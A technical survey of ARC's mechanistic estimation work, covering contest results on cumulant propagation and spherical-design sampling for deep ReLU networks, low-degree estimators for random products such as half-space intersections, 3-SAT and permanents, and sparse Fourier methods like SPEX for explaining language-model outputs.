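Most of the figures below are participants' own measurements. AI models produced much of the work behind them, with ARC's encouragement. 504aldo, who competed alone, states that Anthropic's model Claude wrote all of the code. Henry (2026) reports in *Stabilizing Cumulant Propagation at Depth 32* that Claude proposed experiments, wrote the code and drafted the text. Henry also surveyed the other Phase 1 write-ups, with AI help, in *A technique census of Phase 1*. His update to the census, under the username jamesrahenry (2026), added fourteen later write-ups.

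The standings here come from the public leaderboards. Prizes depend on a rerun with new networks. AIcrowd was due to announce the winners on 15 November 2026, but does not appear to have done so for either phase by early December.

### Why cumulant propagation failed at 32 layers

Methods that propagate statistics did worse than plain sampling in Phase 1. *Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi* reports a score of about 1.65 × 10⁻⁶ for an estimator based on the algorithm of Wu and colleagues. An erratum to *Stabilizing cumulant propagation at depth 32* gives the regraded score of Henry's entry as 1.77 × 10⁻⁶. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* describes another contestant, who began with covariance propagation, switched to an improved form of sampling and scored 23 times better.

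The participant hyojun_kwon measured how the organizers' third-order algorithm deteriorates with depth. *A technique census of Phase 1* reports that the algorithm's gain fell from 46-fold at depth 4 to 1.3-fold at depth 32, where it was also unstable. The census doesn't name the baseline, but it is presumably second-order propagation, since other participants' figures put the third-order algorithm far behind sampling at depth 32. The third-order algorithm's error grew by factors of 3.1, 7.9 and 11.8 over successive doublings of depth. The fourth-order version ran out of memory on a machine with 122 GB.

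Most of the error came from the means. The participant amalgonim combined the true means with propagated variances and got an error of 1.37 × 10⁻⁶. With true variances and propagated means, the error was 7.07 × 10⁻⁵, about 50 times as large.

Errors in the mean persist because the output of a ReLU network without biases scales with its input. If every activation in one layer is 1% too large, every output is 1% too large, however many layers follow. hyojun_kwon found that an error in the mean passes through each layer almost unchanged, so small errors from 32 layers accumulate. Much of the accumulated error was a shared error of scale. The participant pscamillo multiplied the second-order estimates by 0.992, which cut the squared error about threefold and matched the accuracy of full third-order propagation with 1/500 of the compute. Another participant later fitted nearly the same constant,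 0.9928, but nobody has derived it from the equations.

Correcting each layer separately usually made the result worse. Henry found that the errors of successive layers partly cancel. Random disturbances died out along the chain of layers, while consistent corrections grew, at a ratio of about 16 to 1. When the participant trim_qewas replaced the propagated variances with the true ones, the final answer became 8.5 times worse. The same participant could predict 84% of the variation in each step's error in the standard deviation, but correcting for that error didn't improve the result. Fitted corrections helped only when they were fitted to the chain's behavior with the corrections already in place. Henry's version improved about eightfold on its starting point this way, but still did worse than sampling.

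We also can't reach arbitrary accuracy by adding more cumulants. amalgonim used exact moments to compute the final means from a series like the one given earlier. The error fell to 1.47 × 10⁻⁸ at order four, then rose as later terms were added, as happens with an asymptotic series.

Several of the participants who had concluded that even the third-order term was harmful had its sign wrong. For a ReLU whose input has a positive mean, the Hermite coefficient c₃ is negative, so a positive third cumulant lowers the mean output. With the correct sign, amalgonim's final-layer calculation became about ten times more accurate.

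Team Puffi had more success by approximating the fourth cumulant instead of tracking it. Their method rebuilt it at every layer from at most four patterns derived from the covariance, with fitted coefficients. In their tests on 30 new networks, the method's error was 77% lower than that of third-order propagation and 48% lower than that of fourth-order propagation. The method used half of the contest's budget, while fourth-order propagation needed about 100 times the full budget. Its error was still eight times that of the best published way of choosing inputs.

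### Choosing the inputs instead of drawing them

Several of the strongest documented Phase 1 entries ran the network on a fixed set of inputs, called a spherical design, instead of random ones. *A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator for Mean Activations* (skibidi toilet, 2026) gives the fullest account.

The method begins by removing the length of the input from the problem. Write a Gaussian input as X = RU, where R is its length and U is its direction. The two are independent, and the network M satisfies M(RU) = R·M(U), so

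E[M(X)] = E[R] · E[M(U)].

In 256 dimensions, E[R] is 15.984, so only the average over directions still has to be estimated. With each direction paired with its opposite, this step alone reduced the variance per run by a factor of 1.45.

A spherical design is a finite set of directions over which every polynomial up to some degree has exactly the same average as over the whole sphere. The contest design consists of 129 sets of 256 mutually perpendicular directions. Any two directions from different sets have an inner product of +1/16 or −1/16, so no two sets are closely aligned. In the plane, the same construction gives two perpendicular pairs of directions, one pair rotated 45 degrees from the other. These directions and their opposites point to the corners of a regular octagon.

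In 256 dimensions, the 129 sets of 256 directions and their opposites give 129 × 256 × 2 = 66,048 inputs. Odd-degree terms cancel between opposites, and the arrangement of the sets makes the averages exact at degrees two and four, so the design is exact up to degree five. Any such design made of opposite pairs needs at least 32,896 pairs, and this one has 33,024. The estimator also orients the design randomly for each network, so that no network can happen to line up with it.

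For inputs arranged this way, the first layer reduces mostly to additions and subtractions. This, along with leaving out neurons that rarely fire and using a faster form of matrix multiplication, brought the whole calculation down to 41% of the budget. On 100 new networks, skibidi toilet measured a mean squared error of 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ and a score of 1.07 × 10⁻⁷, about six times better than plain sampling. skye_nygaard built the same design independently and scored 1.55 × 10⁻⁷.

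The design is also a low-degree method, but it runs the network, so its estimate is not mechanistic. It averages the part of the function up to degree five exactly, so all its error comes from higher degrees. skibidi toilet found that degrees up to five account for only about 36% of the variance. This fits the earlier calculation for wide random ReLU networks, in which the average degree of the mean square stays at 1 at any depth. At 32 layers, only about 4% of the mean square is variation, so that variation must have an average degree of roughly 25.

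A bigger design would be impractical, because exactness at degree six requires at least 2.86 million inputs. Rearranging a design of the same size would help very little, at least in infinitely wide networks with 32 layers. For these networks, jamesrahenry reports a computer-checked proof by the participant kaileh57 that no fixed set of up to 66,048 directions with nonnegative weights can reduce the expected squared error by more than about 0.023%.

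The public leader at the end of Phase 1 did considerably better. After AIcrowd rescored the entries and two implausibly accurate ones disappeared from the top, the leading entry had an error of 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ with about half the budget. Its author had not published the method. It may give the inputs different weights for each network, which the proof does not cover. Another participant showed that such weights could reduce the error about fivefold, but only by using the true answer to choose them.

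### Third-order propagation at width 1,024

AIcrowd said Phase 2 was meant to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. Spherical designs also become less practical at this width, because a degree-five design in 1,024 dimensions needs at least 1,049,600 inputs, 16 times the budget. The organizers' second-order example scored 3.9 × 10⁻⁷, three times better than plain sampling. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) describes a blend of second-order propagation and sampling that scored 3.0 × 10⁻⁷.

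504aldo's entry, in about tenth place in September, went much further by adding third and fourth cumulants:

| Version | Mean squared error | Share of budget | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organizers' second-order example | 3.93 × 10⁻⁶ | 2% (charged as 10%) | 3.93 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Third cumulant | 4.46 × 10⁻⁸ | 50% | 2.22 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Fourth cumulant rebuilt from the covariance | 2.26 × 10⁻⁸ | 49% | 1.11 × 10⁻⁸ |
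| Small refinements | 2.08 × 10⁻⁸ | 48% | 9.95 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Old contributions compressed | 2.15 × 10⁻⁸ | 37% | 7.90 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Faster matrix multiplication | 2.13 × 10⁻⁸ | 25% | 5.40 × 10⁻⁹ |

The last row is about 220 times better than plain sampling. Without faster matrix multiplication, which would also help sampling, it is about 150 times better.

The third cumulant of 1,024 neurons has about a billion entries, but the activation step requires only those in which a neuron appears at least twice. These are the skewness terms κ(zᵢ, zᵢ, zᵢ), one number per neuron, and the slice κ(zᵢ, zᵢ, zⱼ), an n-by-n matrix. The skewness terms correct each neuron's mean output, as before, and the slice changes the covariance of neurons i and j by c₂(i)c₁(j)κ(zᵢ, zᵢ, zⱼ)/2, plus the same term with i and j exchanged. When 504aldo supplied exact values of both at each layer, the chain reproduced the result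 of the full calculation.

If the slice has relative error e, the final mean squared error rises by about 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ × e², according to a rule that 504aldo fitted to two measurements. Keeping that increase to 10% or less therefore requires a slice error of no more than about 2%.

We can't carry only these two parts forward, because the next weight matrix mixes all the entries, so the slice in one layer depends on entries for three different neurons in the layer before. Keeping only the two parts for older contributions made the final error about 45 times larger.

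504aldo therefore kept the whole third cumulant in factorized form, as a sum of contributions from the layers where they arose. The sum has up to 15 contributions by the end, and most of the computation goes into carrying them through the weights. Old contributions do not fade, and leaving out even one raised the final error about fourfold. 504aldo gives inconsistent figures for the error from keeping only the four or five most recent ones, ranging from about 6 to 50 times that of the full method.

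Contributions do occupy fewer directions as they age. In one of the matrices that describe a contribution, the leading 128 directions held 53% of the total squared size after one layer and at least 92% after five. 504aldo could therefore compress old contributions instead of dropping them. It moved them into a shared set of 384 directions after four layers and 224 after seven, and the two steps together raised the error by about 5%. Compressing further, to 256 directions at the first step, raised the error by 22%.

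Tracking the fourth cumulant as the augmented algorithm does would have taken nearly the whole budget. 504aldo found that the off-diagonal entries of the n-by-n matrix carrying this information were nearly proportional to those of the covariance matrix, with a different constant for each layer. The method calculates the diagonal exactly and fills in the rest from the covariance. In local tests, the error was 4.20 × 10⁻⁸ without the fourth cumulant, 2.23 × 10⁻⁸ with this shortcut and 2.04 × 10⁻⁸ with the full calculation, so the shortcut gave about 90% of the benefit with almost no extra computation.

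Another participant tested the shortcut on other fourth-cumulant entries, those of the form κ(xᵢ, xᵢ, xⱼ, xⱼ). A multiple of the covariance explained 99.8% of their squared size in the first layer but only 5% in the fifteenth. 504aldo replied that the method uses a matrix built mainly from entries with three different neurons, for which the match was at least 95% from the fourth layer on. Nobody has explained why this pattern holds. The constants were also fitted to eight public networks, so the estimate does not follow from the weights alone.

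The leading entries were better still in September. The best had an error of 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ using 16% of the budget, and its score was about half 504aldo's. 504aldo did not know how these entries worked, but argued that no compression of the same representation could use so little of the budget.

### How far the depth-to-width ratio explains the reversal

Wu and colleagues conjecture that tracking cumulants up to order K gives a mean squared error, in units of the output's variance, of at most

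c_K (L/n)ᴷ,

where L is the number of layers, n is the width and c_K depends only on K. Their proofs cover only the dependence on n, and they note that the dependence on L is hard to analyze. The ratio makes sense if each layer adds departures from a Gaussian of order 1/n and later layers do not remove them, which agrees with what 504aldo found about old contributions.

The ratio L/n was 1/8 in Phase 1 and 1/64 in Phase 2, so the law predicts that the third-order error should fall by a factor of 8³ = 512. Participants' figures let us check this. Team Puffi's comparison, as reported by jamesrahenry, implies a third-order error of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ in Phase 1, and 504aldo measured 4.46 × 10⁻⁸ in Phase 2. The sampling scores imply output variances of about 0.042 and 0.079 for the two phases. Dividing each error by its variance gives 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ and 5.7 × 10⁻⁷, a ratio of about 500.

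Such close agreement is partly luck, since the two figures come from different programs and networks. skibidi toilet reports an error of 7.2 × 10⁻⁶ in Phase 1 for a version of the organizers' method that uses more compute, which would make the factor about 300. It also reports 6.8 × 10⁻⁵ for a version that uses little compute. If that version is second-order propagation, its error fell about 32-fold between the phases, compared with a predicted 64-fold.

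Measurements at a single width test the dependence on depth more directly. Team Puffi found that the error grew as L to the power 2.69 for K = 3 and 4.13 for K = 4, close to the predicted 3 and 4. hyojun_kwon's measurements over three doublings of depth give an average power of about 2.7 for K = 3. But the error's growth per doubling rose from a factor of 3.1 to 11.8, while the law predicts a constant factor of 8. A fit to shallow networks would therefore underestimate the error for deep ones.

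The ratio also helps to explain why adding a fourth cumulant in Phase 1 improved accuracy too little to justify the extra compute. Each extra order multiplies the error by L/n, up to constants, and the compute by roughly n. Team Puffi's figures imply that going from third to fourth order only halved the error at 32 layers.

Equal ratios mean similar errors, but not an equal advantage over sampling, because the cost depends on depth and width in a different way. By the count that 504aldo quotes, the factorized third-order algorithm takes about 30n³L² operations. One run of the network takes 2n²L, so the algorithm costs as much as 15nL runs. Under the conjectured law, its advantage over sampling at equal cost is then proportional to n²/L⁴. The table below starts from 504aldo's third-order error in Phase 2 and applies this rule to other networks. It leaves out 504aldo's savings in computation:

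| Width and layers | L/n | Runs that would give the same error | Cost in runs | Advantage over sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 and 2 | 1/128 | 14 million | 7,700 | 1,800 |
| 256 and 4 | 1/64 | 1.8 million | 15,000 | 115 |
| 256 and 8 | 1/32 | 220,000 | 31,000 | 7 |
| 1,024 and 16 (Phase 2) | 1/64 | 1.8 million | 246,000 | 7 |
| 256 and 32 (Phase 1) | 1/8 | 3,400 | 123,000 | 0.03 |

These figures roughly match the gains Wu and colleagues measured at two and four layers. Phase 2 has the same ratio as a network with four layers of width 256, but by this calculation it is about as hard, relative to sampling, as a network with eight layers of that width. 504aldo gained a much larger advantage by cutting computation about fifteenfold and adding the approximate fourth cumulant. In Phase 1, the third-order algorithm would have needed almost twice the compute budget to match 3,400 random runs.

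For second-order propagation, the predicted error is proportional to (L/n)² and the cost is about 2n runs, so the advantage is proportional to n/L². The depth at which sampling catches up should then grow as the square root of the width. jamesrahenry compared sampling with an analytic baseline of this cost at five widths. At Phase 1's width and depth the two were about equal, with a ratio of 1.04 and a 95% confidence interval from 0.75 to 1.38. Starting from that point, the square-root rule agrees with the other measurements:

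| Width | Measured depth at which sampling catches up | Square-root rule |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | below 24 | 16 |
| 128 | about 24 | 23 |
| 256 | about 32 | 32 |
| 512 | 32 to 48 | 45 |
| 1,024 | 48 or more | 64 |

Making a network four times as wide therefore lets second-order propagation match sampling through only about twice as many layers. For the third-order algorithm, n²/L⁴ also implies that this depth limit grows with the square root of width, but the algorithm's advantage disappears faster beyond the limit.

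## Averaging a product of many conditions with a low-degree summary

Cumulant propagation is a deduction-projection estimator, a method that alternates between calculating something exactly and simplifying the result. Another such estimator approximates the probability that many conditions hold at once, such as that all the neurons in a random ReLU layer are active. With only one layer, depth is not an issue, and we can derive which low-degree information the estimator needs to keep.

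The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* treats this problem alongside two counting problems from computer science. All three ask for the average of a product,

E[F(c₁, x) F(c₂, x) ⋯ F(cₖ, x)],

where x is a random input, each cᵢ describes one condition, and F is 1 if x meets the condition and 0 if it does not. The estimator knows every cᵢ. The conditions are themselves random draws from a known distribution, and the estimator only has to be accurate on average over those draws.

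### Multiplying and simplifying

In a ReLU layer, cᵢ is the weight vector of neuron i, which is active when cᵢ·x ≥ 0. The inputs that satisfy this condition form a half-space, which is everything on one side of the plane through the origin perpendicular to cᵢ. We want the fraction of input directions that lie in all k half-spaces. Replacing x with −x shows that this fraction is also the probability that the layer outputs only zeros.

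With three inputs, the half-spaces cut a polygon out of a sphere, and Girard's theorem gives its area from its angles. Gabriel Wu, whose 2025 thesis introduced deduction-projection estimators, points out that no general formula exists in higher dimensions.

The estimator multiplies in one condition at a time. For each one, a deduction step calculates the new product exactly, and a projection step then replaces it with a close match from a simpler family so that its description doesn't keep growing. Without the projection steps, the final answer would be exact.

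Wu's simpler family consists of Gaussian distributions. The method restricts the input distribution to the first half-space, replaces the result with a Gaussian of the same mean and covariance, and repeats this for each remaining half-space. The estimate is the product of the probabilities of these restrictions. Wu describes it as often reasonably accurate, but it can never be zero. For two half-spaces on opposite sides of the same plane, the true probability is 0, but the method gives 0.046.

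ARC's later version keeps a polynomial instead. The method starts with the constant 1, multiplies it by the first half-space's indicator, and replaces the product with the closest polynomial of degree at most d. It then repeats these steps on the result for each remaining half-space. The estimate is the mean of the final polynomial.

### Examples with two and four half-spaces

Suppose two normals have a correlation of 0.5, so that they are 60 degrees apart. The Hermite coefficients of a step at zero are 0.5, 0.399, 0 and −0.399 for degrees zero to three. Putting them into the covariance series given by Wu and colleagues, we get

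P = 1/4 + 0.159 (ρ + ρ³/6 + 3ρ⁵/40 + …),

where ρ is the correlation between the normals. The series in brackets is arcsin ρ, so the exact probability is 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/2π, or 1/3 in this case.

| Method | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Treat the conditions as independent | 0.2500 |
| Polynomial of degree one | 0.3296 |
| Polynomial of degree three | 0.3329 |
| Gaussian projection | 0.3341 |
| Exact | 0.3333 |

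At a correlation of 1/16, which is typical of random normals in 256 dimensions, the degree-one estimate is off by about 6.5 × 10⁻⁶.

With more conditions, the order of multiplication can matter. Take two pairs of half-spaces like the one above, with each pair independent of the other, so that the exact probability is 1/9, or 0.1111. The degree-one method gives 0.1086 if we multiply in one pair and then the other, but 0.1023 if we alternate between the pairs. Alternating is less accurate because, after one condition from each pair, the projection drops a degree-two term that the remaining conditions would have turned into a constant. Keeping degree two gives 0.1086 in both orders.

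### Which functions to keep

Let g be the running product and f the product of the factors still to come, so the answer is E[fg]. If we replace g with a simpler function and call the difference r, the answer changes by E[fr]. Averaged over the random factors in f, the squared error is

E_f[(E_x[f(x)r(x)])²] = E[r(x) K(x, y) r(y)], where K(x, y) = E_f[f(x)f(y)]

and x and y are independent inputs. K is the second-moment kernel of the remaining factors. Like a symmetric matrix, it has orthogonal eigenfunctions, with eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0. If rⱼ is the coefficient of r on the j-th eigenfunction, the squared error is Σ λⱼrⱼ².

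Dropping a part of g therefore adds little error if its eigenvalue is small, even if that part is large. If we can keep only m functions, the m leading eigenfunctions are the best choice for an unknown g. The squared error is then at most λₘ₊₁ times the mean square of g. The Alignment Research Center calls this mechanistic L² sketching.

The eigenvalues add up to the mean square of f, averaged over the random factors, so λₘ₊₁ is at most that mean square divided by m + 1. After i of the k half-spaces, the mean square of g averages 2⁻ⁱ and that of f averages 2^(−(k−i)), so the bound on the squared error of one projection is about 2⁻ᵏ/m. Sampling with N runs has a squared error of about 2⁻ᵏ/N, so keeping about N functions gives a similar error at each projection. A complete proof must also control how the errors from all k projections add up.

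### Why the leading functions are low-degree polynomials

When one half-space remains, K(x, y) is the probability that a random half-space contains both x and y. The two-half-space formula, with the inputs in place of the normals, gives K(x, y) = 1/4 + arcsin(t)/(2π), where t is the cosine of the angle between x and y. When j half-spaces remain, K(x, y) is this probability raised to the power j.

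The kernel depends only on the angle between x and y, so rotating both inputs together leaves it unchanged. The eigenfunctions of any such kernel on a sphere are the spherical harmonics, which are polynomials of definite degree, and all harmonics of the same degree share one eigenvalue. In n dimensions there are about nᴰ/D! harmonics of degree D. Since the eigenvalues have a fixed sum, each eigenvalue at degree D is at most about D!/nᴰ of the total. In 256 dimensions there are 2.8 million harmonics of degree three, so each of their eigenvalues is at most one part in 2.8 million of the total.

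Matching N = 1/ε² runs requires the first omitted eigenvalue to be at most about 1/N of the total. ARC sets d to the largest integer for which nᵈ ≤ 1/ε², so the polynomial has no more than about 1/ε² coefficients. The first omitted eigenvalue is then small enough, up to a factorial factor, because nᵈ⁺¹ > 1/ε². At a width of 256, matching 65,536 runs requires a degree-two polynomial with 33,153 coefficients.

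The polynomial can give an estimate that competes with sampling even when it approximates the product badly, because the remaining random factors are unlikely to correlate strongly with any particular high-degree part of the product. For example, with 50 random half-spaces, the product is the indicator of a rare event, which a quadratic approximates very badly.

Approximating the indicator itself would be much harder. *Proper Agnostic Learning of Functions of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) proves that a polynomial of degree at most a constant times log K · log(1/τ)/τ² can approximate any intersection of K half-spaces to within an average error of τ. For ten half-spaces and an error of 0.001, about the size of the probability, that bound is 16 million times the constant.

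The projection also has to be fast. Ordinary least squares would need a matrix with about 1/ε² rows and columns, so the running time would grow as 1/ε⁴. ARC avoids this by using Hermite polynomials, which suit the problem because each half-space depends on x in only one direction. If we take the half-space's normal as the first axis, multiplying by its indicator changes only the first factor of each Hermite product.

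The resulting algorithm takes on the order of k(log 1/ε)²/ε² operations, compared with kn/ε² for sampling. By these formulas, sampling is faster only when 1/ε exceeds 2^√n. With 256 inputs, sampling needs more than four billion runs to reach that accuracy.

### Counting the solutions of random 3-SAT formulas

A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₄ or x₇", each of which requires at least one of its three literals to be true. The number of satisfying assignments is 2ⁿ times the probability that n random bits satisfy every clause. If we write the bits as ±1, and let s be +1 for a plain bit and −1 for a negated one, the indicator of a clause is

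7/8 + (s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + s₃x₃)/8 − (s₁s₂x₁x₂ + s₁s₃x₁x₃ + s₂s₃x₂x₃)/8 + s₁s₂s₃x₁x₂x₃/8.

Treating two clauses as independent gives a probability of 49/64 that both hold. If they share one bit, the true probability is 50/64 when the bit has the same sign in both and 48/64 when the signs differ. The degree-one terms account exactly for the difference from 49/64.

Because the literals are chosen at random, relabeling the bits or swapping +1 and −1 for any bit does not change the distribution of clauses. This symmetry makes the kernel depend only on the fraction a of bits on which two assignments agree. A random clause is true for both assignments with probability 3/4 + a³/8. The kernel's eigenfunctions are the parities. Parities on the same number of bits share an eigenvalue, which never increases with the number of bits, so the best summary again consists of low-degree terms.

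The half-space and 3-SAT algorithms both fit a framework based on Gelfand pairs, which are settings where symmetry alone determines the eigenfunctions. The Alignment Research Center reports that both algorithms roughly match or outperform sampling, up to logarithmic factors.

Matching the accuracy of sampling can be easy, however. With 100 bits and 400 random clauses, the average fraction of assignments that satisfy the formula is about 6 × 10⁻²⁴, which is still about eight million solutions. Sampling would almost never find one, so an estimate of zero would be as accurate as sampling with any practical number of samples.

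*Computing the probability of intersection* (2025) proves a stronger kind of guarantee, which bounds the relative error even when the conditions are not random. But it requires each condition's probability of failure to be below a limit that shrinks as the conditions become more interdependent. This limit is never above 1/27, so the guarantee does not cover 3-SAT clauses, which fail with probability 1/8.

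### Permanents of random matrices

The permanent of an n-by-n matrix of zeros and ones is the number of ways to choose n ones with no two in the same row or column. Here the random input x is a permutation that assigns a column to each row, and the factor for row i is the entry in column x(i). The average of the product is the permanent divided by n!.

Computing the permanent exactly is #P-complete, so it is as hard as counting the solutions of a 3-SAT formula. According to *Permanents of matrix ensembles* (2026), the fastest known general algorithm takes on the order of n·2ⁿ operations.

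For random entries, we can again write down the kernel K. The entries that two permutations choose in a random row are both 1 with probability 1/2 if the permutations choose the same column, and 1/4 otherwise. So K depends only on the number of remaining rows in which the two permutations choose the same column. The counterpart of a low-degree term is a function of the columns assigned to a few rows. This symmetry does not quite fit the theory of Gelfand pairs, and the Alignment Research Center's algorithm does worse than sampling by more than logarithmic factors.

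Matrices with random entries of +1 and −1 are much easier. The products for any two different permutations are uncorrelated, so every eigenvalue is the same and no function is more useful than another. The permanent divided by n! is an average of n! uncorrelated terms, so its mean square is 1/n!. Guessing zero for a 20-by-20 matrix therefore has a mean squared error of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹, while sampling N permutations has an error of about 1/N.

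If we evaluate m of the terms, we should add them up and divide by n!, not by m, because the terms we evaluated provide no information about the rest. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* uses the same rule to explain what "mechanistic" means. An estimator may choose at random which parts of a calculation to examine, but it must not assume the other parts are similar.

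### Factors with few Fourier terms and random signs

The Alignment Research Center also has a method that relies on random signs instead of symmetry. It applies to functions with few nonzero Fourier coefficients, including those that depend on only a few bits, and to products of linear functions. The coefficients can have any magnitudes as long as their signs are random. A 3-SAT clause has eight nonzero coefficients, so the method gives a second algorithm for 3-SAT, which also roughly matches sampling.

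The method simulates random walks on sets of bits. These walks come from multiplying out the Fourier expansions, where each sequence of choices of one term per factor gives a walk. Each term multiplies the current parity by another, which adds some bits to the set and removes others. A walk contributes to the mean only if it ends at the empty set, so the mean is a sum over walks that start and end there. For k clauses there are 8ᵏ walks, too many to list.

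### Correlated and learned half-spaces

These methods need the remaining factors to be random in a way that we can describe and diagonalize. ARC believes that, apart from some details, it can also handle half-spaces whose normals are Gaussian with mean μ and covariance aI + bμμᵀ, which gives the same variance in every direction orthogonal to μ. ARC has no solution for a general covariance.

If the normals have mean zero, we can change variables so that they have equal variance in every direction, but then the inputs no longer do. Low-degree polynomials may also be the wrong functions to keep. In an extreme case, all the normals lie in one plane of the 256-dimensional input space. With 33,153 coefficients, we can represent every polynomial of degree up to two in all 256 inputs, or every polynomial of degree up to 256 in the two directions that span the plane. The second choice is clearly better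 here.

The problem is also unsolved for learned half-spaces, because training can arrange their normals in ways that would almost never occur at random. For two half-spaces with opposite normals, the true probability is 0, but the estimate is 0.091 at degree one and 0.064 at degree three. ARC suggests that the estimator may need an explanation of this structure, learned during training, but leaves open whether half-spaces are simple enough to do without one. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* acknowledges that ARC does not yet fully understand any nontrivial problem of this type.

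Wu tested the Gaussian version on very small networks trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. Each pattern of active neurons, combined with each choice of the largest and second-largest inputs, gives an intersection of half-spaces on which the network is correct. The network's accuracy is the sum of the probabilities of these intersections. There are up to 49,152 of them for the smallest network and about 10¹⁶ for the largest, so Wu tracked only the 10,000 most probable pieces at each step.

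For the smallest network, the estimate was many percentage points too low. Even so, further training to maximize the estimate usually produced more accurate networks than ordinary training had. Maximizing a smoothed measure of accuracy, computed from samples, usually produced even more accurate ones.

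## Estimating interactions in language models from masked queries

The estimators described so far use a network's weights, and most of their guarantees require those weights to be random. For trained language models, researchers usually estimate Fourier coefficients by hiding parts of a prompt and recording how the output changes, which also works when the weights are secret. The resulting polynomial describes the model's response to one prompt and its masked versions.

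### From a prompt to a Boolean function

We divide the prompt into n features, which can be words, sentences, documents or image patches. A mask sets each xᵢ to +1 if we keep feature i and −1 if we replace it with a placeholder. There are 2ⁿ masks, and we need a single number for the model's response to each. For a classifier, this is usually the score of one class. For a model that writes text, Kang and colleagues take the model's answer to the full prompt and use the average log-probability per token that the model assigns to that answer given the masked prompt.

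The response is now a function f of n bits, so it has a Fourier expansion. The coefficient on one word is half the average change in f when we restore that word. Coefficients on larger sets of words capture interactions. In "Her acting never fails to impress", for example, methods that score words separately assign positive sentiment to "never" and "fails", while a term for the pair can represent the double negative.

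The mean f̂(∅) is an average over random masks, not over natural inputs. With 100 words, about 96% of uniformly random masks keep between 40 and 60 of them. The earlier formula for biased bits uses the same coefficients to compute the average when we keep each word with some other probability. If we keep every word, the score is the sum of all the coefficients.

### Four ways to learn the coefficients

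The simplest method is the low-degree algorithm of Linial, Mansour and Nisan. Since f̂(S) is the mean of f(x)xˢ, we query the model on N random masks and average this product for every set S up to a chosen size. We can use the same queries to estimate every coefficient. With 100 words, there are 5,051 coefficients up to degree two, 166,751 up to degree three and about 4.1 million up to degree four.

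Finding the large coefficients this way takes far fewer queries than reconstructing the function. Suppose f lies between −1 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 12,600 queries are enough to estimate all 166,751 coefficients to within 0.05 with 95% probability, so any coefficient above 0.1 in magnitude can be distinguished from zero. But each estimate can have a mean squared error of up to 1/12,600, and these errors can add up to about 13 over all the coefficients, while the mean square of f is at most 1. Reducing the total to 0.01 could take 16.7 million queries. It is therefore better to keep only the large estimates and set the others to zero.

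Averaging can find only the terms listed in advance. A search that Goldreich and Levin devised for cryptography finds large coefficients at any degree. Kushilevitz and Mansour used it in 1991 to learn decision trees. The search queries pairs of masks, x and y, that agree from word j + 1 onward and are independent on the first j words. For any subset A of the first j words, the average of f(x)f(y)xᴬyᴬ is the sum of squared coefficients over all sets whose members among the first j words are exactly A. If this sum is below θ², none of these sets has a coefficient as large as θ, and the search drops them all. Otherwise, it splits them according to whether they contain word j + 1.

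Because the squared coefficients add up to at most 1, at most 1/θ² groups remain at each stage. For θ = 0.1 and 100 words, the search needs on the order of 10,000 pairs of queries at each of 100 stages, or two million queries in total, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

Regression needs fewer queries if most coefficients are near zero. A common method for this case is the LASSO, which fits all the candidate terms together and penalizes the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, setting many coefficients to exactly zero. Results from compressed sensing suggest that the number of queries needed should grow in proportion to the number of large coefficients, but only logarithmically with the number of candidate terms. However, the computation still has to include every candidate term, and with 1,000 words there are about 167 million terms up to degree three.

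The fourth approach, a sparse Fourier transform, avoids listing the candidates by choosing masks with a special structure.

### SPEX

SPEX, the method of Kang and colleagues, is a sparse Fourier transform for masked prompts. For 100 words it works as follows:

1. Take eight control bits and assign each word a random subset of them. The parity of that subset decides whether to keep the word, so the 256 settings of the control bits give 256 masks.
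2. Query the model on these masks and take the Fourier transform of the 256 outputs. This gives 256 totals, each the sum of the coefficients on about 2⁹² different sets. If only one of those coefficients is large, the total is close to its value.
3. To find out which set it belongs to, choose a group of words, switch each of them between kept and masked in all 256 masks, and query again. The coefficient on S changes sign if the group contains an odd number of the words in S. Forty groups give 40 signs, which together identify S.
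4. Repeat the whole process with two more random assignments, so that large coefficients that share a total in one assignment are likely to be separate in another. After identifying a coefficient, subtract it from the other totals that include it. This may leave another coefficient on its own, so continue until no more appear.

The total is 3 × 256 × 41 = 31,488 queries, where the 41 counts each original mask and its 40 altered versions. Switching one word at a time would take 100 groups instead of 40. SPEX takes its groups from a BCH code, an error-correcting code from digital communications, set to correct up to five errors. Each word in S counts as one error, as does each wrong sign. The decoder can therefore identify a set of three words despite two wrong signs. It can also retry after flipping the least certain signs, but it can never return a set of more than five words.

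Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on movie reviews with DistilBERT, a small sentiment classifier, and on two question-answering datasets with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The features were sentences for HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, and words for DROP, whose questions involve operations such as counting and addition. The number of queries ranged from 16,128, for prompts with 8 to 11 features, up to 43,008, for prompts with about a thousand or more.

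The measure of success was faithfulness, or R², the share of the variance in the model's output that the fitted polynomial predicts on 10,000 new random masks. The baselines were regressions that included every term up to a given degree. Dashes mark fits that were too expensive to compute:

| Task and number of features | Degree one | Up to two | Up to three | Up to four | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
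| Reviews, 8–15 words | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 0.68 | 0.90 | – | – | 0.93 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | – | – | – | 0.71 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.53 | – | – | 0.58 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.48 | – | – | – | 0.55 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | – | – | – | 0.63 |

SPEX did about as well as the best regression on short prompts and clearly better than the linear fit on long ones. On the longest reviews, it used an average of 82 terms, fewer than the number of words. Shapley values, a popular way to assign credit to individual features, scored −17.3 on the same reviews, far worse than predicting the mean. They are designed to add up to the output for the full prompt, not to predict the output when half the words are missing.

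### ProxySPEX and the hierarchy assumption

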